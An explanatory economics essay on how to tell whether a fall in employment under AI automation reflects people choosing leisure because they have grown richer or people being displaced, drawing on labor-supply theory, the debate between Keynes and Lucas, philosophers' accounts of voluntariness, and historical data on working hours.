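# Telling voluntary from involuntary withdrawal from work under AI automation

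## Why the same fall in employment can be a gain or a loss

Artificial intelligence could lower employment by making people so rich that they no longer want a job, which economists would call voluntary withdrawal from work. It could also lower employment by reducing employers' need for human labor, so that people lose jobs they wanted to keep or can find only much worse-paid ones. This is involuntary withdrawal, or displacement. The employment rate can fall by the same amount in either case, but people are better off in the first and worse off in the second, and a government that confuses the two will choose the wrong policy.

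In *AI, Unemployment and Work*, an April 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the George Mason University economist Alex Tabarrok compares two ways of cutting work by 40%. Either 40% of people have no job while the rest work full hours, or everyone works 60% of full hours, which is about a three-day week. The total amount of work is roughly the same, but most people would call the first outcome a catastrophe and the second wonderful. Tabarrok concludes that the difference "boils down to distribution". He is optimistic about distribution because he expects AI to make many people more productive, including people with few skills, and thinks governments have more control over how work is shared out than over AI's total effect on it. They could, for example, declare an AI dividend and add holidays. He also points out that annual working hours in the United States have fallen by about 40%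 since 1870 without a matching rise in unemployment.

Employers may use the time that automation saves to produce more instead of shortening the working week. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, an article for Fortune, interviewed Tabarrok and set his view beside remarks from executives who were filling the saved time with more output. The chief technology officer of Dun & Bradstreet had cut eight hours of work to two and concluded that he could now get twenty hours' worth done. These remarks suggest that productivity gains will not shorten the week automatically, but a few executives are weak evidence about the whole economy, and their remarks concern what firms do with a productivity gain rather than what workers would do with a higher income.

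Tabarrok's calculation also ignores whether people chose to work less. The 40% without jobs might be contented early retirees living on dividends, and the three-day week might be a cut in hours and pay that workers did not want. Judging either case requires knowing what alternatives people had.

### Why people work, and when they stop

Economists analyze those alternatives with a simple model of labor supply. CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can*, a unit of an online textbook, applies it to a student with a 70-day summer break and a shop job at $90 a day. If she takes *d* days off, she can spend 90 × (70 − *d*) dollars, so each day off costs her $90 of consumption. Given the preferences the textbook assumes, she works 36 days and earns $3,240.

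Now suppose someone gives her $1,000. This is unearned income, because she gets it whether or not she works. Her wage is still $90, so she gives up the same amount for each day off, but she is richer and takes more time off. She works 31 days, earns $2,790 and spends $3,790. This is the income effect, the change in how much people work when they become richer and their wage stays the same. She spends $550 more than before and earns $450 less. Her marginal propensity to earn, which is the change in labor earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income, is therefore −0.45. That figure comes from the textbook's illustrative curves, not from data on real behavior. CORE Econ also includes an example of a student who spends the whole $1,000 and works as much as before.

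A raise has two opposing effects. If the shop across town offers $130 a day, the student is again richer, which pulls her toward free time, but a free day now costs her $130 in lost pay, which pulls her toward work. The textbook separates the two effects with a hypothetical lump sum that would improve her living standard as much as the raise does, while her wage stays at $90. The sum would be about $1,400, and with it she would take seven and a half more days off. This is the income effect of the raise. The higher cost of a free day then leads her to work eleven and a half more days. This is the substitution effect, the change in how much people work when an hour of work pays more or less and their living standard is held constant. On balance, she works four more days than she did at $90. If she had a stronger taste for free time, the same raise could make her work less.

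The student is deciding how much to work, which economists call the intensive margin. The decision whether to work at all is the extensive margin, and it depends on the reservation wage, the lowest wage at which a person would take a job. People work if an employer has a job for them and their potential wage, the wage they could realistically earn if hired now, is at least as high as their reservation wage. Unearned income usually raises the reservation wage, because another dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty.

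A bookkeeper earns $25 an hour and would do the job for as little as $15. If she stops working, employment falls by one person, whether she gains or loses. Suppose she comes into a large dividend income and would now work only for $30 an hour or more. She quits and is better off, since she could have kept both the dividends and the job. Suppose instead that software takes over most bookkeeping and the best offer she can find is $12. She stops working, and in a narrow sense she has turned a job down, but she has lost the $10 an hour by which her pay exceeded the least she would have accepted. Or suppose the going wage stays at $25 but she is out of work because nobody is hiring. Economists call it job rationing when more people want jobs at the going wage than employers will hire. She loses the same $10 an hour in this case.

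Dividends, rent and government payments matter so much to forecasts about AI because they make people richer without raising the reward for another hour of work. They have an income effect and no substitution effect to offset it. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Bharat Chandar uses this to explain why European aristocrats, who lived on land rents, left work to the lower classes, while today's high earners work longer hours than the poor. The aristocrats could earn little from an extra hour, whereas a modern lawyer or surgeon gives up a lot of money by going home early. Chandar offers this as a likely explanation and does not test it, but it follows directly from the model.

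### The forecast that people will choose to stop

Chandar wrote his essay to explain an answer he had given to the *Wall Street Journal*, which asked a panel of 16 economists about AI's effect on the economy. The newspaper published the results in June 2026, in Furman (2026), *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI*. By Chandar's count, five expected a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected net growth, which leaves one panelist unaccounted for. The five who expected a loss were Chandar, Daron Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo and Justin Wolfers. They also said that AI was more likely to replace workers than to complement them, and that it would reduce demand for white-collar jobs.

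These counts are less informative than they look, because panelists could interpret the question in different ways. Chandar took "net jobs" to mean the labor force participation rate, the share of people working or looking for work, among those of prime age (25 to 54). He considered a horizon of about 50 years and held everything except AI constant. Another panelist could reasonably have considered total hours, or the next five years. Chandar suspects that the eight who answered "no change" meant a very small change or a very uncertain one.

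His own reasoning runs mostly through labor supply. He expects AI to make the economy much richer and goods cheaper and better. He also expects high returns to capital, which people will receive by owning assets or through payments from governments and civic institutions. That income reduces the need to work and does nothing to raise the reward for working. Wages may rise as well, but he thinks the income effect of higher wages will eventually outweigh the substitution effect. Participation therefore falls, and mainly because people can live decently without a job. As an illustration he imagines a government that pays everyone a million dollars a year: fewer people would work, and welfare would rise enormously. (If it paid the million only to people with a 40-hour week, he adds, a lot of people would work 40 hours.)

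The strongest evidence against this forecast is in Chandar's own essay. The United States has grown far richer over several decades, yet the share of households with children that have at least one working adult has stayed near 90%. People in rich countries have taken more leisure mostly by working shorter hours. Chandar expects participation to fall in the future because the form of income will change. Past growth reached most households as higher wages, which reward work, but he expects much of the coming growth to reach them as capital income, which they would receive whether or not they worked.

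He lists several ways he could be wrong. AI might not produce a large jump in productivity, because some tasks that only humans can do still limit the economy, and most households would then still need their wages. People might keep working because they like it, as work and leisure become harder to tell apart. Or the things money can buy might become so good that people keep wanting more money, and substitution effects would then grow faster than income effects.

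Chandar's first reason for doubt deserves the most attention because it can hold even if productivity takes off. A household still needs its wages if the new capital income goes to someone else. Chandar says he has made no claim about inequality. He expects more people to own capital as its value rises, but a commenter on the essay pointed out that if investors anticipate the gains, share prices rise at once and the profit goes to those who already owned the shares. Chandar's argument shows how a fall in participation could be good news, but not that any particular fall is, because that depends on who owns the assets.

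### The forecast that employers will need fewer people

The displacement view begins with labor demand. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 framework, production consists of tasks. Automation lowers demand for workers when machines take over tasks that people used to do, but raises it through higher productivity and newly created tasks. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports that in their later study of industrial robots in American local labor markets, one additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

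The estimated effects on employment and wages are both negative. If people had left work because they had grown richer, employers would have been competing for fewer workers and wages should have risen. When employment and wages fall together, weaker demand for workers is the more likely cause. The estimate is for factory robots, and AI may have different effects, but any fall in employment can be compared with the change in wages in the same way.

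*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models how AI might displace workers in the United States by 2030. In the model, AI automates tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which reduces demand for those workers. Because firms are slow to cut pay, part of the fall in demand leads to lost jobs instead of lower wages, and the people who lose their jobs must look for work in other occupations, which are hard to enter.

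| Outcome in 2030 | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
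| Unemployment rate of cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the country becomes a third richer, but nearly all the new income goes to owners of capital. Workers as a group gain almost nothing, and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They add that no society has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

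The split between wages and profits depends on an assumption about how easily the economy can add machines and data centers. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9% below the no-AI path if capital is slow to expand, and 30% above it if capital can expand without limit at a constant return. The paper does not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper.

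Korinek and colleagues take the supply of labor as given, and for the present question this assumption matters more than any of the model's numbers. Capital income rises by 81% in the model, but nobody stops working to live on it. Even without AI, 3.8% of the model's workers are unemployed in normal times, and any unemployment that AI adds is displacement by construction. In Chandar's long-run account, by contrast, most people who leave work choose to. A real economy with that much new capital income would have both displaced workers and people who chose to leave, and its employment rate would count them the same way.

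Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so not everyone who had lost out would be counted. In *Why AI Advancements May Push Some Workers Out of the Labor Force*, a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Leukhina (2026) models an AI that makes skilled workers enormously productive. Some other workers may then leave the labor force, and they are easily mistaken for people who have chosen leisure.

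Over a longer horizon, the difference between the two forecasts is mostly about who owns the computing power. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. Wages settle at or below the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker, and on average they are higher than before such AI existed. But the economy keeps growing and wages do not keep up, so labor's share of income tends toward zero and most income goes to the owners of computing power. If nearly every household owned some, people would be too rich to need jobs, as in Chandar's forecast. If few did, most people would still depend on a wage, and the leisure would go to a small class of owners. The answer that Restrepo and Chandar both gave the *Journal* is consistent with either outcome.

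The two forecasts can also both be right at different times. Chandar, with Erik Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen, has found that entry-level hiring has slowed in jobs exposed to AI, and he warns of a "messy middle" in which the economy adjusts slowly and people struggle to switch to new kinds of work. He expects greater wealth to make jobs less necessary only in the long run.

### The order of the judgment

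Stevenson (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, kept apart two matters that arguments about automation often merge: what happens to employment and people's time, and who receives the extra income. Judging an actual fall in employment requires evidence on both. The work goes in this order:

1. Define a voluntary exit. The definition has to settle awkward cases, such as the bookkeeper who turns down $12 an hour after years at $25.
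2. Predict how much less people would choose to work after an income gain of the size that has occurred, using evidence from past gains. Doing this before looking at the employment data gives the data a chance to contradict the prediction.
3. Check who gained. An income effect requires income, so the people who stopped working should be the ones whose dividends, transfers or wealth went up.
4. Read the official statistics on people without work, including whether they want a job and what has happened to wages.
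5. Ask people what wage they would accept, or test it by offering them jobs.
6. Value the change for the people affected. One measure is the equivalent variation, the sum of money that would have changed a person's welfare, at the old prices and wages, by as much as the event did. For the student whose pay went from $90 to $130 a day, it was the lump sum of about $1,400. For a bookkeeper whose job has disappeared it is negative.

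## Deciding when leaving work counts as voluntary

The everyday distinction between quitting a job voluntarily and losing one involuntarily is too crude for judgments about AI, because a person may quit after a deep pay cut, and an employer may lay off someone who was about to retire happily. The main candidates for a better test are whether the person would work at the going wage, who ended the job, what the person says about it, and whether the person had an acceptable alternative. These tests classify common cases differently, and none of them shows whether the person gained or lost.

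### Would the person work at the going wage?

The best-known definition of involuntary unemployment in economics comes from John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Keynes imagines that the cost of living rises slightly while money wages stay the same, so that every wage buys a little less. If the number of people willing to work at that money wage and the number employers want to hire would then both exceed the number now employed, some people are involuntarily unemployed. They are not holding out for better pay, since they would take a job even if its wage bought slightly less than it does today.

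In *Lucas on Involuntary Unemployment* (2003), the economist Michel De Vroey restates this for a single person, who is involuntarily unemployed if they would work at the going wage, or even for somewhat less, but cannot find an employer. De Vroey calls this "forced leisure", as opposed to "chosen leisure".

Keynes excluded several groups from involuntary unemployment. He did not count a person who works eight hours but could work ten as unemployed for the other two, and he classed people briefly between jobs separately, as "frictionally" unemployed. He also excluded workers who withdraw because they won't work for less than a certain real reward. This last exclusion matters a great deal for AI because it groups a bookkeeper who turns down work at $12 an hour with a contented early retiree.

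Drawing the line there made sense for Keynes, who wanted to explain mass unemployment and found it implausible that Americans were out of work in 1932 because they obstinately refused lower pay. His test still shows whether extra hiring at today's wages would bring people back to work, but he did not design it for an economy in which the wage for a whole occupation has collapsed.

### Lucas's objection

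Robert Lucas, the American economist who led the reaction against Keynesian theory in the 1970s, thought economists should drop the distinction altogether. In a 1978 essay that De Vroey quotes, Lucas argued that involuntary unemployment is a concept Keynes invented in the hope of explaining a real fact, the large swings in total unemployment, and is not itself a fact for economists to explain. Lucas did not think anyone could sort unemployed people into voluntary and involuntary cases, even in principle, by looking at the decisions they face. He reasoned that all unemployment is partly involuntary, because nobody chooses to lose a good job, and also partly voluntary, because a person who has lost one can always find some job at once if a bad enough job will do. In 1987 he added that people who lose jobs usually spend time unemployed although temporary work is readily available, so economists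 should explain why they prefer unemployment to the alternatives.

If Lucas is right, it makes no sense to ask how much of a fall in employment people chose. A translator who has lost her clients to software and does not take a cleaning job has picked the best option open to her, just as a shareholder who retires at 45 has.

De Vroey agrees with Lucas that Keynes should not have split unemployment into two types, and that every case mixes choice and constraint. But he points out that this also counts against Lucas, whose models treat everyone without a job as entirely voluntarily unemployed. De Vroey also distinguishes what people plan from what they manage to do. A person can decide she wants a job at the going wage and still find that no employer will hire her. Lucas's models rule this out by assuming that markets always clear, meaning that everyone who wants to sell at the going price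 finds a buyer. That assumption does not follow from the idea that people choose rationally.

Against the claim that alternatives always exist, De Vroey gives conditions under which someone has none:

- Jobs are short even in the market for unskilled work.
- The person cannot live on other income.
- The only self-employment open to them is something like begging.
- They really are looking for work and are not just claiming benefits.

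These conditions are strict. De Vroey counts an accountant who finds no accounting work and will not drive a cab as voluntarily unemployed. If AI eliminated most office work while warehouses were still hiring, none of the workers it displaced would count as involuntarily unemployed.

A more practical reply is that the distinction is useful if it helps a government choose between policies, even if some individuals are hard to classify. Uneasy Money's *On the Labor Supply Function* (2022), a blog post on Keynes and Lucas, explains that Keynes introduced the distinction to show why wage cuts would not cure mass unemployment. Lower wages will raise employment if people are out of work because they are asking for too much pay, but if they are already willing to work for less and nobody is hiring, a government has to try something else.

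Lucas is right that everyone without a job has made some kind of choice, so the presence of a choice cannot be the test. But the cases differ in how people's options changed. The translator and the shareholder each took the best option available, but hers had become worse and his had become better. Lucas himself writes that a worker who loses a good job "has suffered a capital loss". Someone who retires on a windfall has had a capital gain, and nothing in Lucas's argument removes that difference.

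### Who ended the job, and what the person says

It is fairly easy to establish who ended a job, and official statistics on quits and layoffs record it. Lucas observed in *Models of Business Cycles* (1987) that one side usually decides alone to end a job. *Robert Lucas on the voluntary and involuntary unemployment distinction* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It, 2016) reproduces the passage.

Whether the employer or the employee ends the job can depend on how the employer responds to the same bad news. Suppose a firm pays an employee $3,000 a month, and software reduces her value to the firm to $900. If the firm cuts her pay to $900, she resigns, and the separation is a quit. If the firm thinks a pay cut of that size would hurt morale, it dismisses her, and the separation is a layoff, though her loss is the same. The test also can't classify people who never had a job to lose. This is a serious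 gap for AI, because the slowdown that Chandar and his coauthors found was in entry-level hiring.

The alternative is to ask people for their reasons, which records of pay and dismissals don't contain. But their answers depend on what work they think they can get. Kimberly Harrington, a freelance copywriter in Vermont whose clients had included Apple and Nike, told Quartz (2026) that she began looking for the perfect full-time job two years earlier, when her children left for college. At first she considered only "the best of the best" openings. Later she reached the point of "I will take anything." Her answers in the first month would have suggested that she had high standards, but two years later they would have suggested that she could not find work.

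People may adjust to losing work by ceasing to want it, or may prefer to describe themselves as retired. A man who says after three years without work that he does not want a job may be telling the truth, but he may have wanted one badly when he lost his. His answer is good evidence of what he wants now, but weaker evidence of how he came to be out of work. Asking about specific wages, as economists do to measure reservation wages, avoids some of these problems.

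### Did the person have an acceptable alternative?

Philosophers have approached the problem by asking when it is fair to expect people to bear the bad consequences of their choices. In a passage from her book quoted by the blog Dissoi Blogoi (2006), the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti answers that a choice is non-voluntary, or forced, if and only if the person makes it because no alternative is acceptable by an objective standard. She was arguing against libertarians such as Robert Nozick, who held that a worker choosing between a bad job and starvation acts voluntarily as long as nobody has violated the worker's rights.

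Olsaretti's two best-known examples distinguish voluntariness from freedom. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she would die on the way, so she stays. She is free to leave, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence she cannot cross, and is perfectly happy there. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily, since the fence is not her reason for staying.

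The standard for an acceptable alternative has to be objective, because otherwise anyone could escape responsibility by being fussy. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, gives the example of a party guest who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink. It would be odd to say he was forced to drink it.

Colburn also amends the definition in two ways. First, he points out that it depends on people's reasons, and therefore on their beliefs. A bank manager who opens the safe for a robber with an unloaded gun acts non-voluntarily if she believes the gun is loaded. Second, an alternative is unacceptable only if it threatens the person with serious harm, beyond what anyone could reasonably expect them to bear. Moral objections do not count, and an option is not unacceptable merely because a much better one exists. Olsaretti, in a reply also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*,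 accepts the point about beliefs but thinks the moral character of the options should count.

Unlike the going-wage test, this test can classify work at the going wage as non-voluntary. In Colburn's example, a man takes a farm job with dangerous pesticides because he would otherwise starve. He is working non-voluntarily, even at the going wage. An AI dividend large enough to live on would make him better off and make his decision voluntary, whether he then quit or stayed.

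The test is much less useful for detecting losses, because Olsaretti's standard identifies hardship, and people can lose a lot without reaching it. Suppose the bookkeeper has a husband with a decent salary. She could stay at home in reasonable comfort or take the $12 job. Both options are well above the level of serious harm, so her exit counts as voluntary, even though she has lost about half her earning power.

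It is also hard to say where hardship begins. Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* objects that options are acceptable to a greater or lesser degree, while Olsaretti needs a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable. This doesn't refute her, since laws often draw sharp lines through continuous quantities, as with the voting age, but it makes her test awkward for counting voluntary exits. If moving the line from $1,000 to $1,500 a month turned a million voluntary exits into forced ones, the count would depend mostly on where someone had put the line.

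### Three routes out of work

A numerical example shows more exactly where the tests go wrong. A woman has $1,000 a month of unearned income and a job that pays $3,000 a month. Economists represent how well off she is with a utility function, which gives a higher number to situations she prefers. Hers is ln(*c*), the natural logarithm of her monthly consumption, minus ln 2 if she works, because work is tiring and takes up her time.

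Since ln(*c*) − ln 2 = ln(*c*/2), working is as bad for her as having her consumption halved. With unearned income *y* and wage *w*, she chooses between consuming the equivalent of (*y* + *w*)/2 if she works and *y* if she doesn't, so working is better when *w* is greater than *y*. Her reservation wage therefore equals her unearned income, which is $1,000 at the start.

At a wage of $3,000, she works and consumes $4,000. Half of that is $2,000, so she is as well off as she would be with $2,000 a month and no job. The same conversion lets us compare every situation. She could stop working by three simple routes, and one combination of them also matters.

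| What changes | Unearned income | Wage | Value to her of working | Value to her of not working | Would she work at this wage? | Better off than before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | $1,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | Yes, and she does | – |
| Higher unearned income | $4,000 | $3,000 | $3,500 | $4,000 | No | Yes |
| Lower wage | $1,000 | $900 | $950 | $1,000 | No | No |
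| No job offered | $1,000 | $3,000 | $2,000, if hired | $1,000 | Yes, but cannot | No |
| Higher unearned income and no job offered | $2,500 | $3,000 | $2,750, if hired | $2,500 | Yes, but cannot | Yes |

When her unearned income rises to $4,000, she leaves work and her position improves from the equivalent of $2,000 to $4,000. When her wage falls to $900, she leaves and her position worsens to $1,000. When her job disappears and nobody else is hiring, she also ends up at $1,000. The pay cut and the lost job harm her equally, yet the going-wage test classifies her exit as voluntary after the pay cut and involuntary after the lost job.

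De Vroey writes that any shift from involuntary to voluntary unemployment is good news, because it means that more people have a real range of options. But the example shows that people may benefit little from such a shift. If the woman has lost her job and then turns down an offer of $900 a month, her unemployment changes from involuntary to voluntary, but she is no better off financially.

Most of the harm from a falling wage also comes before anyone leaves work. The woman keeps her job as her wage falls from $3,000 to $1,000, and her position worsens from $2,000 to $1,000. She quits only when the wage drops below $1,000, when further cuts can no longer hurt her, so the employment rate would not reflect her loss until it was complete.

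AI might well lower her wage and raise her unearned income at the same time. Suppose her wage falls to $900 and she also starts to receive a dividend. She leaves work whatever the size of the dividend, because her original unearned income of $1,000 was already more than $900. She breaks even only if her total unearned income reaches $2,000, so a dividend of $500 would leave her worse off by the equivalent of $500 a month. An analyst might easily conclude that she had grown rich enough to stop working, because she would have 50% more unearned income than before, be out of work and be turning down the going wage.

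If the dividend brings her unearned income to $2,500, she is better off than before, but she still didn't leave because she was wealthier. At her old wage of $3,000, she would have kept working and been even better off, at $2,750. In this range, the pay cut makes her leave, and the dividend more than compensates her for it.

The last row of the table reverses both results of the pay cut. Her unearned income rises to $2,500, but her job disappears. She wants to work at the going wage and cannot, so her unemployment is involuntary by Keynes's definition, yet she is better off than before. A country that paid a generous AI dividend while jobs were scarce could have many people in this position.

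To judge an exit, we therefore need to know whether the worker would work at the wage now on offer and whether she is better off than before. The exit resembles the happy withdrawal that Chandar forecasts only if she would not work at that wage and is better off, and even then a pay cut may have prompted it. The bookkeeper who refuses $12 is no better off than before, and she is displaced if her pay fell because employers needed less of her labor.

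The example makes simplifications that matter in practice. The woman gets only money from her job, and a person who enjoyed the work or the company would lose more if it disappeared. The dollar figures also don't carry over to real people, whose losses economists have to estimate by other means. A job can also become worse without any change in pay. If her work became so unpleasant that it was like dividing her consumption by five instead of by two, working would be worth only $800 to her. She would quit a $3,000 job even though her wage and unearned income hadn't changed, and the reason would not appear in wage statistics.

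### People who quit before the loss arrives

Some people leave work because of a loss they expect but have not yet suffered. On 6 November 2026, the Guardian published Amelia Penniman's report on Americans who had left white-collar careers because they expected AI to hollow them out. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026), a blog essay, describes her interviews. Vanessa Hsia, 30, gave up public relations after nearly a decade to study for a master's degree in comparative literature. A former advertising producer called Kara left to concentrate on acting and works as a barista. A software engineer who asked to be called Chris joined the police in a large East Coast city. He had not been laid off or told that his job would go. The Guardian cautioned that these were individual stories, not evidence of an exodus.

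Two of the three still have jobs, so they would not lower the employment rate. The same was true of many of the people in Yoder (2026), *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, an article on people leaving office jobs for teaching, health care and the trades. Only someone like Hsia might leave the labor force, perhaps just until she finishes her degree.

Chris's exit looks voluntary by all four tests. He would not take his old job at the going wage, he ended it himself, he describes leaving as his own decision, and keeping a software engineer's salary was surely an acceptable alternative. Colburn's point about mistaken beliefs gives only limited grounds for calling the exit involuntary, even though a person who sincerely thinks a career is doomed may feel there is no alternative to leaving. Colburn argues that a heavy drinker who gives up alcohol to avoid an early death does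 so voluntarily, because one more drink would not kill him. Chris's case is similar, since one more month in his job would not have ruined him.

People in this position may still have suffered a real loss. Suppose the woman with $1,000 of unearned income and a $3,000 job learns that the job will vanish in a year. She can move now to a lasting job that pays $2,400, but the opening will be gone by next year. Assume she looks two years ahead, gives both years equal weight and saves nothing. If she stays, she has the equivalent of $2,000 a month in the first year and $1,000 in the second, which her utility function makes as good as a steady $1,414. If she moves, she has the equivalent of a steady $1,700, so she moves. Before the news, she could expect the equivalent of a steady $2,000. The coming job cut has therefore left her $300 a month worse off, even though it has not happened yet.

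"Better off than before" must therefore mean better off than before the news. By the day before she resigned, she was already worse off, and quitting recovered part of the loss.

Her decision also depends on how likely she thinks she is to lose the old job. With these numbers, she should move if she puts the chance above about 47% and stay if she puts it lower. If the true chance is 10% but she believes it is 80%, she gives up $600 a month in pay for protection she probably did not need. AI has still made her worse off, but because her forecast was wrong, not because demand for her work fell. It is hard to know which description fits Chris. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of software developers will grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, as SmarterArticles notes, but a ten-year projection is an unreliable guide to an occupation that AI is changing this fast.

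Leaving early makes sense in the example only because the other job will not be available later. If she could still take it a year later, she would do better to keep collecting her $3,000 until the end. People who quit ahead of a loss may have a similar reason, such as an age limit for recruits or a fear that others will soon compete for the same places. They may also have reasons that have little to do with forecasts. Hsia spoke of burnout and an industry that chased quantity over quality. Chris said that AI had taken much of the thinking and fun out of coding, so his loss had already begun when he left, as it had for the woman whose work became unpleasant at an unchanged wage.

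The fact that a person could have stayed in a job does not by itself make leaving it a free choice. De Vroey considers the opposite case, an older skilled worker who stays in a declining industry until his firm goes bankrupt. Someone with a demanding view of personal responsibility could say that he is voluntarily unemployed because he should have foreseen the decline and left when he was younger. De Vroey thinks that a less demanding view, which expects less foresight, would make him involuntarily unemployed. The demanding view would count workers in a dying occupation as voluntarily unemployed whether they quit early or stayed to the end, so no amount of displacement could ever produce an involuntary case.

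## What long-run history says about income and working hours

Workers in rich countries earn many times what their great-great-grandparents earned and spend far less of their lives at work. The size of this decline in working time gives a first estimate of how much less people choose to work as they grow richer. The form of the decline also matters, because shorter weeks and earlier retirement look very different in the statistics from people in their thirties leaving the labor force.

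### Working hours since 1870

*Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (Huberman and Minns, 2005) compiles annual hours per worker for 14 countries.

| Annual hours per worker | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1938 | 1950 | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 1,756 | 2,008 | 1,853 | 1,878 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,200 | 2,112 | 1,758 | 1,653 |
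| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 1,760 | 2,045 | 1,696 | 1,443 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,187 | 2,372 | 1,696 | 1,463 |

American working hours fell by 39% between 1870 and 2000, and almost nine tenths of the fall came by 1950. German hours kept falling after 1950 and by 2000 were 55% below their 1870 level. The American working week shrank from 62 hours in 1870 to 48 in 1929. Between 1870 and 2000, days off rose from 4 a year to 20 in the United States and from 13 to more than 42 in Germany. People also start work later, retire, and live longer, so the share of their lives that Americans spend working has fallen even more. Tabarrok estimates on Marginal Revolution that it fell from about 30% to about 10%.

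The series probably overstates the trend a little, because the figures before the Second World War cover only full-time production workers, while those from 1950 onward cover everyone with a job, including part-timers. The series also starts in 1870, which may have been close to a peak. Whaples, an economic historian at Wake Forest University, cites an estimate that annual hours in the United States rose by around 10% over the nineteenth century.

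Not every fall in hours in the table was voluntary. Americans worked 24% fewer hours in 1938 than in 1929 because the Depression had left employers with too little work, and the federal government urged firms to share out what remained. Hours rose again after World War II.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) to persuade readers that the slump was a temporary setback in a long rise in living standards. He expected that in about a hundred years people would need to do very little work but would still want some out of habit. He suggested sharing the work through "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" (passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work).

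Keynes was right that people would take part of their economic gains as free time, but he badly overestimated how much. He predicted a fifteen-hour week, or 780 hours a year, by 2030. Americans averaged 36 hours a week in 2000, counting vacations, and even the Dutch, who worked the least of the 14 nations, averaged 26. To get from 48 hours a week in 1929 to 15 in 2030, Americans would have had to cut their hours by nearly 1.2% a year, more than twice the pace that rich countries have sustained over the long run.

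### What happens to hours when wages double

In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2016) report that hours per person in 25 countries fell by a little under half a percent a year between 1870 and 1998. They explain this slow, steady decline with an income effect that slightly outweighs the substitution effect.

Suppose a worker has no other income and her wage doubles. If she keeps the same hours, her consumption doubles too, and an extra dollar matters less to her. If it matters exactly half as much as before, the income and substitution effects cancel and she has no reason to change her hours. Most macroeconomic models assume that the two effects cancel. If an extra dollar matters less than half as much, she works less.

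The simplest example of such preferences gives a worker with consumption *c* and hours *h* a utility of

*c*^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − ψ*h*^(1+1/θ)/(1+1/θ).

The part before the minus sign is the benefit of consumption, and σ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as consumption grows. The part after it is the burden of work. A higher ψ means that she dislikes work more, and a lower θ means that the burden climbs more steeply with each added hour. She keeps adding hours until what one more hour buys is worth no more to her than the trouble of working it:

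*w* × *c*^(−σ) = ψ*h*^(1/θ).

Since she lives on her wage, *c* equals *wh*. Substituting this in makes her hours proportional to *w*^(−ν), where ν = (σ − 1)/(σ + 1/θ). If σ is greater than 1, hours fall as wages rise, and they fall faster the larger ν is. Boppart and Krusell also prove that hours can fall steadily as wages grow steadily only if utility depends on *c* × *v*(*h* × *c*^(ν/(1−ν))), where *v* decreases as hours rise. When ν is positive, a given number of hours is more of a burden to people as they grow richer.

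Productivity has grown by roughly 2% a year while hours have fallen by roughly 0.4%, which makes ν about 0.2. At that value, doubling the wage multiplies hours by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87. People work 13% less and consume 74% more, so they take most of the gain as goods. A fourfold rise in wages cuts hours by 24%, and a tenfold rise by 37%. Wages would have to rise about eightyfold to bring the American average down from 36 hours a week to Keynes's 15.

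Two other sets of data imply responses of similar size. According to the World Inequality Database (2025), working hours worldwide fell from about 3,200 a year in 1800 to 2,100 in 2025, while output per hour rose from €0.70 to €16 in constant prices. This is a fall in hours of about 9% for each doubling of output per hour. Comparisons between countries today, discussed below, give about 10%.

These numbers are a rough check on any claim that people are working less because they have grown richer. By the same arithmetic, wages would have had to quadruple in nine years to explain the drop in American hours between 1929 and 1938. They did not, so the size of the drop alone rules out rising wages as its main cause.

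The check works only for income that arrives as wages, or as wages and capital income growing in step, as in Boppart and Krusell's model, so it does not cover the dividends and government payments in Chandar's forecast. A worker with a σ of 1.75 and a θ of 0.5 has a ν of 0.2. If her wage doubles, she works 13% less. If her wage stays the same and she receives a dividend equal to her old earnings, she works 35% less. Other combinations of σ and θ fit the historical trend equally well, but with θ between 0.25 and 1, they imply that the dividend would reduce her hours by anywhere from 27% to 47%. Economists therefore cannot infer how people respond to unearned income from the long-run record, and they study lottery winners to measure it.

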